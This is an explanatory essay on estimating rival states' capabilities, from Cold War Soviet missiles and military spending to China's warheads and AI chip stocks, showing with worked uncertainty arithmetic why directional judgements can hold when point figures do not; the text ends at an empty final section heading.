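# Communicating uncertain estimates of rival capabilities: point figures and directional judgements

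## What does an estimate of a rival's capability claim?

Governments, and the researchers who advise or watch them, work hard to estimate the strength of rival states. During the Cold War, the United States wanted to know how many missiles the Soviet Union had and how much it spent on its armed forces. Analysts now ask similar questions about China's nuclear warheads and its AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run AI models. Rivals hide much of this information, so estimates usually rest on partial evidence and a series of assumptions. An estimate may be a point figure, which is a single number for an uncertain quantity, or a directional judgement, which is a claim about order or change (such as who has more or whether a quantity is rising) with no figure for how much. The two can deserve very different amounts of trust, even when the same analyst draws both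 from the same evidence.

A single report can combine claims of different strength. Sherman Kent, then chair of the CIA's Board of National Estimates, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). An officer reporting on a photo reconnaissance flight points to a map and says that there is a new airfield there, with a longest runway of 10,000 feet. He adds that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. He then says that the terrain would let the owners lengthen the runways and work the field into their system of strategic bases, and that it is possible they will. If he feels bolder, he says that they probably will.

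Kent examined the evidence for each of these. The airfield and its runway are about as close to fact as intelligence gets, because the crew knew where the aircraft was and the camera recorded what lay below. The claim that the field is military rests on strong circumstantial evidence: the only aircraft on it are military, and the support buildings look like those at known bases. Kent put its certainty at about 90 percent. The officer has almost no evidence that the runways will be lengthened, and there may be nothing yet to find, since the Blanks may not have decided. A listener who concludes that the Blanks are getting a new strategic base has mistaken a guess about the runways for a fact.

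Capability is what a rival could do with what it has or can build, and intention is what its leaders mean to do. Forecasts of capability often depend on a guess about intention. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a 1959 estimate that the State Department has since published, American analysts called their judgement of Soviet force goals the estimate's "critical feature".

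### Claims about a quantity

Most estimates of a rival's strength concern an amount rather than a single object such as an airfield, and these claims can also be weak or strong. From weakest to strongest, an analyst might say that the thing exists, that it is growing, that A has more of it than B, that A has roughly three times as much as B, or that A has 2.8 million.

One good sighting is enough to show that a capability exists. In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear forces, and several other organisations revealed three new fields of missile silos in China, with room for up to 320 launchers. It was much harder to determine how many of the silos held missiles. The federation's *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* (2025) put the number at around 30, while the Pentagon's report on China's military for the same year put it at more than 100.

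Indirect evidence can sometimes show that a capability exists when nobody has seen it, and may even set a minimum for its size. In June 1961 the CIA (1961) could not confirm the location of any Soviet launch site for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) outside the test range, but its analysts thought they had reasonably good evidence for at least two to four working complexes. Chip smuggling is a present-day case. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, used indictments and investigative reporting to find evidence of smuggled hardware in China equivalent to nearly 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Its median estimate was higher, at 660,000, because the researchers inferred that more smuggling had gone undetected.

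To claim that a rival's capability has grown, an analyst needs at least two observations of the same thing, made on different dates with similar coverage. Otherwise a change in what the analyst knows can be mistaken for a change in the capability itself. In another 1961 estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, American intelligence made a "sharp downward revision" to its count of Soviet ICBMs, settling on 10 to 25 launchers. It did so because it had new information, not because the Soviets had dismantled any missiles. New information can also raise an estimate. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zakaria estimated how many chips smugglers took into China in 2025. His median rose from the equivalent of 240,000 H100s to 312,000 after news broke of one alleged smuggling plot, although the news did not change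 how many chips had been smuggled.

To say that A has more than B, an analyst needs only to show that the lowest plausible figure for A is higher than the highest plausible figure for B. Sometimes the analyst needs even less. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million, with Huawei's chips also weaker on average. If these estimates are right, Huawei will be behind on total computing power, and the analyst can say so without calculating either company's total.

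A ratio requires more, because researchers must measure both sides on the same scale and count a similar share of each. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the United States about three-quarters of the AI supercomputer performance in its dataset and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. If the dataset included most of the American machines but only half of the Chinese ones, the true ratio would be closer to 2.5 to one. But researchers do not need the world total or a complete count of either side to estimate a ratio.

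A point figure is the most demanding kind of estimate because it requires either a full count or a sound value for every input to a calculation. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) puts China's stockpile at approximately 620 warheads. Zakaria estimated China's AI chips at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100s.

Stronger claims mostly imply weaker ones. Sound totals for both sides give the ratio, and the ratio shows which side is ahead. But knowing that A is ahead gives neither total. Claims about growth are somewhat separate, because B's stock can rise every year while B stays far behind. A point figure for one country alone doesn't show which side is ahead, which is easy to forget when the number is large.

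### Why analysts multiply instead of counting

Analysts estimate a rival's capabilities when they cannot count them. "Estimating", as Kent put it, "is what you do when you do not know." China publishes no official data on its nuclear forces, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out, and it stores warheads apart from missiles, so a photograph of a silo does not show how many warheads there are. Chips are even harder to count, because they fit in a suitcase and a Chinese company can remotely use chips located in another country. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves firms with headquarters in China, and none would tell him.

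What analysts do instead is to count something visible and multiply it by quantities that they know from samples, documents or inference. Each of these inputs is a factor. For a missile force the sum might look like this:

operational launchers = sites × launchers per site × share operational

The CIA's *Evaluations of Soviet Surface-to-Surface Missile Deployment 13th Revision* lists 105 confirmed and probable ICBM sites with 238 launchers, 188 of them considered operational. That is about 2.3 launchers per site, with 79% of launchers operational. The number of sites, the launchers per site and the operational share each need their own evidence. A site shows up in a photograph if an aircraft or satellite passes over it on a clear day, but analysts have to judge from the equipment and progress on the ground whether its launchers are operational. The CIA (1961) treated such questions separately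 in an annex on Soviet ICBMs, with headings for suspected areas, launchers per site and the time a site takes to become active.

The first factor is often an estimate too. In July 1961 the American *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–3–61* put the number of Soviet air-defence missile sites at 350 to 400, "each with six launchers", which multiplies out to 2,100 to 2,400 launchers. The analysts had not seen every site, so they reasoned from the pattern of deployment, the age of the programme and how much of the country their intelligence covered. The figure of six therefore had to hold for unobserved sites as well as observed ones.

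AI chips have a longer chain. A factory prints many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and some of them come out defective. The good ones still need memory and packaging before anybody can use them, and the finished chips differ a lot in speed. Hence:

computing capacity = wafers × usable chips per wafer × share assembled × performance per chip

In an invented example, a chipmaker gets 30 usable chips from each of 10,000 wafers, or 300,000 chips. If it can assemble 80% of them, it has 240,000. If each does 0.6 times the work of an H100, together they have the capacity of 144,000 H100s.

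Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) made a real estimate of this kind for Huawei's Ascend chips in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. They estimated 805,000 units for 2025 and thought a reported figure of 200,000 was far off. In their account, the share of chips assembled was the factor that mattered. They expected SMIC, the Chinese factory operator, to make enough silicon for about a million of the better Ascend model and almost half a million of an older one. Huawei could not finish them all, because each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, and China's stock of foreign memory was running out. An analyst who looked only at wafers would have reached a much higher total.

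The choice of what to include can matter as much as the value of any factor. For 2026, Patel and colleagues expected Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend chips, and Huawei to make fewer than a million in all unless more foreign memory arrived. Epoch AI's later estimate has nearly the same number of chips using Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, 240,000, although for a newer model, but its total is 1.5 million. Half of those chips use a slower kind of memory, which Patel and colleagues had excluded as unsuitable for leading language models, and most of the rest use stockpiled or smuggled memory. The two teams mainly disagree about what to count besides the chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory.

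### What a stock of chips includes

The last factor in the chain, performance per chip, needs a common unit. Analysts mostly use the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 equal 880,000 H100e.

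H100e measures only a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed, but memory, software and the links between chips also affect what a chip can do in practice. For example, Nvidia designed the H20 for China under American export rules, and Zakaria counts nearly 1.5 million of them as only about 224,000 H100e. Yet he says an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for inference (running a finished model, as opposed to training one). Any total in H100e therefore understates the capability of a country that holds many H20s and mainly wants to run models.

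A compute stock is the total capacity of the AI chips that a country or company owns or can use, and researchers have to specify which they are counting. Suppose that an American firm owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese one. The chips are American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use, so two careful researchers could publish quite different figures for "China's compute" and both be right. Zakaria counts by access: his total covers chips that Chinese buyers purchased legally, chips that were smuggled in, chips made by Chinese companies, and chips that Chinese users reach over the cloud. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* sorts machines by location. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates what AI developers use and separates this from what they own. Some of the chips counted as owned may not be running, since Epoch AI's sales data include chips that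 have reached the customer but may not yet be in operation, and Zakaria does not subtract chips that have burnt out.

### Ranges, likelihood and confidence

Few analysts who publish a point figure believe it is exactly right, and many attach a 90% range, which they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Zakaria gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for China's stock. If he judges his own uncertainty well, the true value should fall outside about one in ten of his 90% ranges.

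Zakaria used a Monte Carlo simulation to get the range for the most obscure parts of his total. In this method, the analyst gives each uncertain factor a spread of plausible values, and a computer draws one value at random from each spread and works out the total. The computer repeats this many times, 200,000 in Zakaria's case, and the range is the middle 90% of the results. The range depends entirely on the spreads the analyst chose, so a source of chips that the analyst never thought of will not widen it.

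Likelihood is the probability that a statement is true. Confidence is how sound the basis for that judgement is. For a fair coin, the likelihood of heads is 50%, but confidence in that number is very high because everyone understands coins. When Kent's officer says that the Blanks "probably" will lengthen their runways, he claims a likelihood well above 50%, since Kent tied such words to numerical odds. But he has almost no evidence, so confidence in his judgement is low. A second photograph might change his mind completely, whereas another toss would hardly change anyone's estimate for the coin.

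In ordinary usage, "confidence" can mean either. When Zakaria writes that he has "90% confidence" in a range, he is stating the likelihood that the true number lies inside it. He expresses confidence in the other sense elsewhere in the article, where he writes that he trusts the total to within an order of magnitude and would be shocked if it were much more accurate than that. An order of magnitude either way would run from 280,000 to 28 million, much wider than 1.8 to 4.8 million.

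## Why can the direction be reliable when the figure is not?

An estimate that may be off by a factor of ten is a poor guide to how many warheads or chips a rival has. It can still show who has more if the gap is large or if the worst errors affect both sides in the same way.

Country A wants to know how many nuclear warheads country B has. A's analysts have found 50 missile sites in B. They think that each site has 4 launchers, that B has built 2 missiles per launcher and that each missile carries 3 warheads, so they multiply:

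50 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 1,200 warheads

Their 90% range for each of the four factors runs from half their estimate to double it, so they expect between 25 and 100 sites, between 2 and 8 launchers at each site, and so on. *Uncertainties* (Frey, Penman and colleagues, 2006), a chapter of the guidelines that governments use to estimate their greenhouse gas emissions, defines ranges in the same way. The two problems are alike because governments also multiply estimates, such as the tonnes of fuel their country burns and the emissions from each tonne.

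### Multiplying uncertain factors

In the worst case, every factor is twice as high as the analysts think, and B has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times as many warheads as they estimate, or 19,200. If every factor is half as high, B has 75. A range from 75 to 19,200 would be almost worthless. But if the four errors are independent, they will rarely all go in the same direction. If B has more sites than the analysts think but fewer warheads on each missile, the two errors partly offset each other.

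Logarithms show how much offsetting to expect, because they turn the multiplication into an addition:

ln(warheads) = ln(sites) + ln(launchers per site) + ln(missiles per launcher) + ln(warheads per missile)

The error in the logarithm of the total is therefore the sum of the errors in the four logarithms. The usual measure of how far values spread around their average is the standard deviation, σ. When errors are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add up:

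σ² (total) = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄²

Statisticians call this adding in quadrature. The standard text is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of the international measurement and standards organisations. It includes the step of taking logarithms, which turns a product into an exact sum.

If the errors in the logarithms follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. A 90% range of a factor of 2 either way therefore gives a standard deviation, σ, of ln 2 / 1.645, or about 0.42. Combining four such errors in quadrature gives √4 × 0.42, or about 0.84, which is twice the error in a single factor. The combined 90% range is then a factor of 4 either way. For B's warheads, the analysts' range runs from 300 to 4,800, and the chance that B has more than 19,200 is about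 one in 2,000.

If analysts multiply k quantities and know each to within a factor of n, they know the product to within a factor of n^√k when the errors are independent, and n^k when all the errors move together. With nine quantities and n = 2, those factors are 8 and 512.

Many spreadsheets do this sum with percentages instead of logarithms. Frey and colleagues also give that version, but warn that it works well for products only while the standard deviation of each factor is below about 30% of its mean. With larger errors, it understates the uncertainty and hides its lopsided shape. In their example, a range that should run from 65% below the mean to 126% above it comes out as plus or minus 100%. For a missile force, that range would put the lower limit at zero, even if analysts had photographs of some of the missiles.

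Because the squares of the logarithmic errors add, the least certain factor contributes most of the uncertainty in the product. If analysts know three factors to within 10% and the fourth to within a factor of 3, they know the product to within a factor of 3.04. Knowing the first three exactly would only reduce that to a factor of 3.

Independence is a strong assumption, because an analyst who overrates B's industry may overestimate the launchers, the missiles and the warheads. Correlation measures this link, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always move together. In the warhead example, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of factors would widen the range from a factor of 4 to a factor of about 9, and a correlation of 1 would give the full factor of 16.

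JCGM illustrates the danger with ten electrical resistors of 1,000 ohms each. A technician calibrates all ten against the same reference resistor, whose own value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and then connects them in series. The uncertainty of the total resistance is 1 ohm, because if the reference is off, all ten resistors are off in the same direction. Adding in quadrature would wrongly give 0.32 ohms. JCGM suggests treating the common influence as a separate input with its own uncertainty. A's analysts could do this by adding the quality of B's industry to their model and letting the other factors depend on it.

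### Adding uncertain terms

Some totals are sums. Suppose that B gets AI chips in three ways and that the analysts have a 90% range for each: 1,000,000 that B buys legally (plus or minus 10%), 500,000 that it makes at home (20%) and 900,000 that it rents abroad (40%). What matters in a sum is the error in chips and not the percentage. Here the errors are 100,000, 100,000 and 360,000. In quadrature:

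√(100,000² + 100,000² + 360,000²) ≈ 387,000

B therefore has 2.4 million chips, give or take 387,000, and most of that error comes from the rented ones. Learning the first two numbers exactly would reduce the error only to 360,000, while halving the error on rented chips would reduce it to about 229,000.

A term in a sum has to be both large and badly known to set the range in this way. If the analysts also estimated that B had smuggled in 20,000 chips, and this number was accurate only to within a factor of 3, it might be 40,000 too low, which hardly matters in a total of 2.4 million. In a product, an input that is wrong by a factor of 3 makes the result wrong by a factor of 3, however small the input is.

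Subtraction is riskier. If B has 1,000 warheads (give or take 50) and has put 900 of them on missiles (give or take 45), it has 100 in storage, give or take 67. The analysts know the first two numbers to within 5%, but the number in storage only to within 67%. Frey and colleagues describe the same problem when a government estimates household fuel use by subtracting transport, industrial and commercial use from total consumption. They recommend applying the uncertainty to the better-known total where possible.

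The range for a sum of independent estimates is narrower than the one you get by adding up the low ends and then the high ends, because the estimates are unlikely to all be near the same end at once. For B's chips, the three low ends add up to 1.84 million, but the lower limit for the total is about 2.01 million. PetroWiki, an online reference for petroleum engineers, has a similar example. A company makes a cautious forecast for each of its assets, one that it has a 90% chance of beating. The equally cautious forecast for all the assets together is well above the sum of the separate forecasts.

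Adding up the ends of the ranges is correct only if all the errors move together. In *Comparative study of aggregations under different dependency assumptions*, Crovelli (1985) tried four assumptions about how strongly the errors for different oil basins were linked, from fully dependent to fully independent. The mean for the world was the same each time, but the range became narrower as the links weakened. Errors are usually partly linked. When the U.S. Geological Survey added up its estimates of oil and gas for 48 regions of the Arctic, it had its assessors specify a correlation for each pair of regions. According to *Aggregation methodology for the circum-arctic resource appraisal* (2010), the range would have been too narrow if the errors had been treated as totally independent and too wide if they had been treated as totally dependent.

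Adding medians causes a subtler problem. The median is the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. If a quantity has a median of 100 and analysts know it to within a factor of 4, its upper limit, 400, is 300 above the median, but its lower limit, 25, is only 75 below. This long upper tail raises its mean to about 143. Means always add, but medians of lopsided quantities do not. The sum of two such independent quantities has a mean of about 285 and a median of about 232, which is more than the 200 their medians add up to. This is because a very high term raises the sum by much more than a very low one can reduce it. With ten terms, the median of the total is about a third higher than the sum of the medians. PetroWiki lists the adding of medians among the shortcomings of methods that give a single figure. An analyst who adds up middle estimates for each source of B's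 chips will tend to get too low a total.

### The chance of naming the leader correctly

Suppose A knows from its own records that it has 7,200 warheads, and analysts estimate that B has 1,200. The estimated ratio of A's warheads to B's, R, is 7,200 / 1,200 = 6. Only B's number is uncertain, so the analysts know the ratio to within the same factor of 4 as B's number, with σ at about 0.84.

A is ahead if the true ratio is above 1, which is the same as saying that its logarithm is above 0. The analysts' estimate of that logarithm is ln R. They have named the wrong leader only if they overestimated it by more than ln R, which is ln R / σ standard deviations. The normal cumulative distribution, Φ, converts a number of standard deviations into a probability:

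chance of naming the leader correctly = Φ(ln R / σ)

A sixfold lead is ln 6, or 1.79, on the log scale, and dividing by 0.84 gives 2.13 standard deviations. Φ(2.13) is about 0.98, so there is only about a 2% chance that B is ahead, even though the analysts cannot say whether B has 300 warheads or 4,800. If A had 1,800 warheads, its estimated lead would be 1.5-fold, or 0.48 standard deviations, and the chance of naming the wrong leader would be 32%.

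The same formula gives the chance of error for other leads and ranges:

| Estimated lead | Ratio known to within a factor of 2 | Factor of 4 | Factor of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 17% | 32% | 40% |
| 2-fold | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| 3-fold | 0.5% | 10% | 26% |
| 6-fold | under 0.1% | 2% | 14% |

A 90% range leaves 5% on each side, so when the estimated lead is as large as the factor of uncertainty, the chance of being wrong about who is ahead is 5%. This applies to a twofold lead if analysts know the ratio to within a factor of 2, and to a fourfold lead if they know it to within a factor of 4.

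The relevant uncertainty is in the ratio of the two countries' capabilities. An outsider who estimates each country's capability to within a factor of 4, with independent errors, knows the ratio only to within a factor of about 7. An estimated sixfold lead then has a 7% chance of being illusory, compared with 2% if only one country's capability were uncertain.

The smallest percentages are only rough. JCGM cautions that probabilities close to 1 are rather uncertain, because analysts know little about the extremes of a distribution and are not sure of σ. Overconfidence makes this worse. If the analysts' "90%" ranges for the ratio contain the truth only 60% of the time, a range of a factor of 4 corresponds to a σ of about 1.65, and the chance that a sixfold lead is wrong rises from 2% to 14%. Because of overconfidence, Frey and colleagues suggest that interviewers ask experts how they would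 react to values outside the range they have just given.

### Errors that cancel

The outsider who estimates both countries' warheads may compare them more accurately than the factor of 7 suggests. Suppose she assumes 3 warheads per missile on both sides, and the truth is 2. She estimates 3,600 for A and 1,200 for B, when they have 2,400 and 800. Both totals are 50% too high, but the ratio of three to one is exactly right. This is a shared error, meaning that it affects both sides of the comparison alike, so it cancels out in the ratio.

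The size of the gap is less reliable. In this example she thinks A is ahead by 2,400 warheads, but the real lead is 1,600. If she had instead overlooked 400 stored warheads on each side, the true totals would be 4,000 and 1,600. Her gap would then be right, but her ratio would be three to one when the real one is 2.5 to one. In both cases she is right that A is ahead.

Shared errors are especially common in trends, which compare the same country at two dates. Suppose A's analysts look again a year later and find 150 sites instead of 50. They keep the other three factors the same, so their estimate of B's warheads rises from 1,200 to 3,600. Has B's arsenal really grown?

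If all the errors in both years are independent, eight errors go into the growth rate, four for each year. Their combined σ is √8 × 0.42, or about 1.19, which puts the 90% range a factor of 7.1 either side of the central estimate, from about 0.4 to 21 times. B's arsenal may have shrunk by more than half, and the chance that it has grown at all is about 82%.

But three of the factors describe how B builds and equips its sites. If B has not changed its practice, analysts who were wrong about the number of warheads per missile in the first year are wrong by the same proportion in the second. Those three errors cancel, which leaves only the errors in the two site counts. σ is then √2 × 0.42, or about 0.60, the range for growth is about 1.1 to 8 times, and the chance of growth is about 97%. The evidence supports the word "growing" only in this case, where the three errors cancel.

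The second year's estimate of 3,600 could still be off by a factor of 4 in either direction, so B could have anywhere from 900 to 14,400 warheads. The analysts can be fairly sure that B is building up, even though they have very little idea of the size of its arsenal.

Frey and colleagues make the same distinction for emissions trends, separating errors that affect the first and latest years equally from errors that affect only the latest year. Errors in the emissions per tonne of fuel tend to be the first kind, and errors in the number of tonnes tend to be the second. Frey and colleagues also point out that correlated errors usually widen the range for a total, but errors correlated between two years narrow the range for the trend.

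In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst handles this by drawing each shared factor once per run and using it for both years. Frey and colleagues give the example of a 2003 study of carbon in American farmland by Ogle and colleagues, who assumed that a farming practice had the same relative effect on the soil whenever a farmer adopted it. They therefore used the same random draws for that effect in both years. They estimated that mineral soils gained 10.8 million tonnes of carbon a year between 1982 and 1997, with a 95% range of 6.5 to 15.3 million. The upper limit is more than twice the lower one, but every value in the range is a gain.

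Analysts need evidence to judge how much of the error cancels. If B moved from missiles with three warheads to missiles with one between the two dates, the errors at those dates differ, and an analyst who assumes they are the same will get a narrow range around the wrong answer. No error cancels when analysts compare B's total with a fixed number, such as a treaty limit, because the limit has no error of its own.

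### How wrong would the estimate have to be?

The probabilities so far depend on the width of the ranges, which analysts often have to guess. The break-even error, which is how wrong an estimate would have to be for the directional judgement to reverse, needs no probability model. For a ratio, it is R. If A has 7,200 warheads and its analysts estimate that B has 1,200, they have the order wrong only if B has more than six times their estimate.

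This becomes more useful when analysts spread the error over the factors. For an error in the site count alone to account for a sixfold lead, B would need 300 sites instead of 50. If all four factors were too low by the same proportion, each would have to be off by a factor of about 1.57, the fourth root of 6. B would then have 78 sites instead of 50, with 6.3 launchers per site instead of 4, 3.1 missiles per launcher instead of 2 and 4.7 warheads per missile instead of 3. An engineer or a photo interpreter can judge whether those numbers are believable without having a view on standard deviations. When the lead is only 1.5-fold, an error of 11% in each factor is enough to erase it (55 sites, 4.4 launchers, 2.2 missiles and 3.3 warheads), and few analysts could rule that out.

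For a total, the break-even error is an amount. If A has 5 million chips and its analysts have counted 2.4 million in B, then B is ahead only if they missed more than 2.6 million. The analysts can ask which factories could have made so many chips and where B would find the electricity to run them. For a trend, the break-even error may be a number of missed observations. A rise from 50 known sites to 150 in a year is an illusion if the first search missed at least 100 sites that already existed.

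Past disagreements suggest how large an error is plausible. Patel and colleagues' estimate of Huawei's chip output in 2025 was four times the reported figure they rejected. A claim of a 1.5-fold lead based on either number would have been unreliable, but a tenfold lead would have held with both. The break-even error doesn't show how likely an error of that size is, so somebody still has to judge whether it could have happened. That judgement is at least about missile sites and factories, which people can investigate.

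### When the direction is wrong too

Directional judgements can fail badly. Around 1960, for example, many Americans wrongly believed in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles. Some of these failures come from errors in the way analysts set up the problem. Frey and colleagues explain that such errors are much harder to quantify than random errors, which the mathematics of uncertainty mainly deals with.

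The simplest reason a direction can be unclear is that the gap is small. In the farmland study, Ogle and colleagues found that, besides the gain in mineral soils, drained or otherwise managed organic soils had lost 9.4 million tonnes of carbon a year, with a range of 6.4 to 13.3 million. The direction of each change is clear, but the net change is a gain of only 1.4 million tonnes a year. If the two errors are independent, its range runs from a loss of about 4 million to a gain of about 7 million, so nobody could tell from these figures whether the soils as a whole were gaining or losing carbon.

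Estimated trends become unreliable when the error changes over time. Suppose that B has 100 sites and that A's satellites cover 40% of the country in the first year and 80% in the second. If B dismantles 30 sites between the two years, the analysts will see 40 sites and then 56. A force that shrank by 30% will look as if it had grown by 40%. Frey and colleagues note that a bias can change whenever the methods or geographic scope of data collection change, so the right correction may differ from year to year. In this example, the analysts could correct for the change in coverage by comparing only the areas that the satellites covered in both years.

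Leaving out a category can reverse the order even if analysts measure everything else perfectly. Suppose country A has 600,000 chips at home and country B has 400,000, so A looks 1.5 times as strong. If B also rents 300,000 chips abroad and A rents none, B is ahead. Counting the chips at home more precisely would only make analysts more confident in the wrong order. The omission changes the order because only B rents chips abroad. If both countries rented 300,000, A would still lead.

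A bias shared by all the sources on one country is also hard to detect, because the sources agree. Suppose three reports each give A a 1.5-fold lead, and each is good to within a factor of 4. If their errors are independent, the average of the three is good to within a factor of about 2.2, and the chance that A is really behind falls from 32% to 20%. If all three got their information about B from the same defector, the average is no better than one report, just as the ten resistors were no more accurate than the reference they were calibrated against. The bias doesn't cancel when A is compared with B, because it affects only the estimate of B. Where analysts know that a source exaggerates, and by how much, JCGM's general advice is to correct the estimate rather than widen the range around a number they know is wrong.

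Deception is worse than bad luck because the rival chooses the direction of the error. B can hide missiles to look weak or build dummy ones to look strong, and it may use several methods at once to create the same impression. The errors then all push the estimate the same way, as when four factors of 2 make 16. The break-even error shows how much deception would be necessary. If A has 7,200 warheads and can see 1,200 in B, then B is ahead only if it has hidden more than five-sixths of its arsenal. If A can see 4,800, B need only have hidden just over a third. Hiding a third of an arsenal is much easier than hiding five-sixths, so deception mainly threatens judgements about close races.

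Two analysts with perfect information can still disagree about who is ahead. Suppose country A has 1,000 chips and country B has 1,500 older ones, each half as fast as A's but with 80% as much memory. B leads by 1,500 to 1,000 on the number of chips. Measured in equivalents of A's chips, B also leads by 1,200 to 1,000 on memory, but A leads by 1,000 to 750 on speed. More spying would not settle who is ahead, because that depends on whether one of B's chips is worth more than two-thirds of one of A's, which in turn depends on what the two countries want to do with them. If B had 3,000 of these chips, it would be ahead on all three measures, and the choice of measure would not matter.

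## What did Cold War estimates of the Soviet Union get right and wrong?

In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending, but its judgement that spending was rising did not change. American forecasts of Soviet bombers and missiles in the late 1950s failed more seriously, because they wrongly predicted that the Soviet Union would be ahead of the United States.

### Counting and pricing Soviet forces

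The Soviet government concealed much of its military spending, so the CIA's analysts built their own total from the bottom up. They estimated how many people the Soviet armed forces employed in a year, how many ships, aircraft and missiles they bought, and how much they built and repaired. They then put a price on each item and added up the results:

spending = quantity × price, added up over all items

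This is the building-block method. A group of outside experts reviewed the CIA's pricing in 1983, and their findings are in the agency's briefing file for its director, *Your Meeting with Your Military-Economic Advisory Panel (MEAP), 21 March 1984* (1984). By then the CIA's computer model included about 1,300 kinds of item.

To get a total in dollars, the analysts estimated what each item would cost to buy in the United States if it kept the Soviet design but was made with American production methods. If a Soviet ship gave its crew less room than an American one, they priced the smaller quarters. They based personnel costs on the job rather than the rank, so where Soviet forces used an officer for work that an American sergeant would do, they counted a sergeant's pay. Personnel made up more than 30% of the dollar total in 1981, and weapons and equipment about 25%.

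The estimated price of a single Soviet weapon could be badly wrong. The analysts first priced one anti-aircraft system, the ZSU 23-4, by comparing it with an American weapon. When engineers later worked out the cost from the Soviet design, the estimate rose to 13.4 times the original. But most corrections were far smaller, and some went up while others went down, so they partly offset each other in the total.

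Totals in roubles were harder. The analysts had Soviet prices for some tanks and aircraft, but for many other weapons they had to convert the dollar price:

rouble cost = quantity × dollar price × roubles per dollar

Errors in a conversion ratio do not cancel out in this way, because analysts used the same ratio to price many weapons. According to *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977), a Business Week article, the CIA took most of its ratios from the prices of related civilian goods. Its last full collection of those prices dated from a Soviet reform in 1955, and the analysts had been updating it for 20 years. If the ratio for electronics was too low, they underestimated the cost of every weapon they priced with it.

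For military research, the analysts did not even have quantities. For many years they started from the official Soviet figure for all science spending, and after 1980 they mostly extrapolated past growth. The outside panel had so little confidence in the results that it recommended leaving research out of the totals. It also warned that a building-block total omits whatever is hard to see, and suggested checking it against a total calculated from Soviet budget and industrial statistics, which the CIA had tried before with odd results.

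### The 1976 revision

According to Business Week, the CIA changed its estimate after one of its analysts and one from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency obtained a classified Soviet assessment of what defence cost. It showed that the CIA's total for 1970 was about half what it should have been. In May 1976 George Bush, then the CIA's director, told Congress that the Soviet Union had spent 50 to 55 billion roubles in 1975, "about twice" the earlier figure.

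Business Week published a breakdown, from which the cost of weapons and construction follows by subtraction:

| Soviet defence spending in 1975 | Before (billion roubles) | After (billion roubles) | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and testing | 9.2 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| Pay, food and personal equipment | 8.5 | 10.5 | 1.2 |
| Maintenance and operations | 4.3 | 11.0 | 2.6 |
| Weapons and construction | 5.5 | 21.0 | 3.8 |
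| Total | 27.5 | 52.5 | 1.9 |

In *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, Noren uses a broader definition of defence and reports a smaller jump for the same year, from 34 billion roubles to between 55 and 60 billion.

The agency said it had been wrong about prices much more than about forces. Noren reports that about 90% of the increase came from a new understanding of rouble prices and costs, and little from the discovery of larger programmes. A senior CIA official told Congress that Soviet arms factories were about half as efficient as the agency had thought. The Soviet Union therefore had about the same tanks and missiles as the agency had estimated, but had used far more of its resources to make them. The agency left its view of Soviet military strength unchanged but raised its estimate of the burden, meaning defence spending as a share of the economy, from less than 8% to between 11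 and 13%.

Business Week pointed out that this explanation could account for only part of the increase. If factories are half as efficient, weapons cost twice as much, but the CIA had raised its figure for weapons and construction almost fourfold. Some critics suspected that the agency had also underestimated the number or quality of Soviet weapons. In the 1973 war, Israel had captured Soviet armoured vehicles that were more sophisticated than the CIA expected. William Lee, a consultant who had worked at the agency for 11 years, thought much of the error was already in the dollar prices before the CIA converted them into roubles.

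The arithmetic shows that efficiency cannot account for the whole increase. The CIA had not necessarily miscounted weapons, since correcting a wrong dollar price or adding a feature it had missed on a tank could also raise the estimated cost. The 1983 panel did not settle the matter because it reviewed neither the 1976 revision nor the counts of forces.

Some of the agency's directional judgements held up after the revision. It had estimated that spending was growing by 3% a year, and it raised that to 4 to 5%. Its dollar figures had already shown a Soviet military effort larger than the American one and growing faster, and they hardly changed, because most of the error was in the rouble estimates.

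The revision undermined other directional judgements. In 1974 William Colby, an earlier director, had told Congress that weapons and construction had fallen from about 40% of Soviet defence spending in 1960 to about 20% in 1972. After the revision, the agency put their share at about 40% throughout the early 1970s, so its figures no longer showed a fall. The agency had also believed that the defence burden had halved, from about 12% of the economy in the mid-1950s to about 6% in the mid-1970s. It now estimated the burden at 11 to 13% for 1970 to 1975 but had no consistent figures for earlier years, and critics thought the burden had been rising since 1960.

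### Growth before and after 1976

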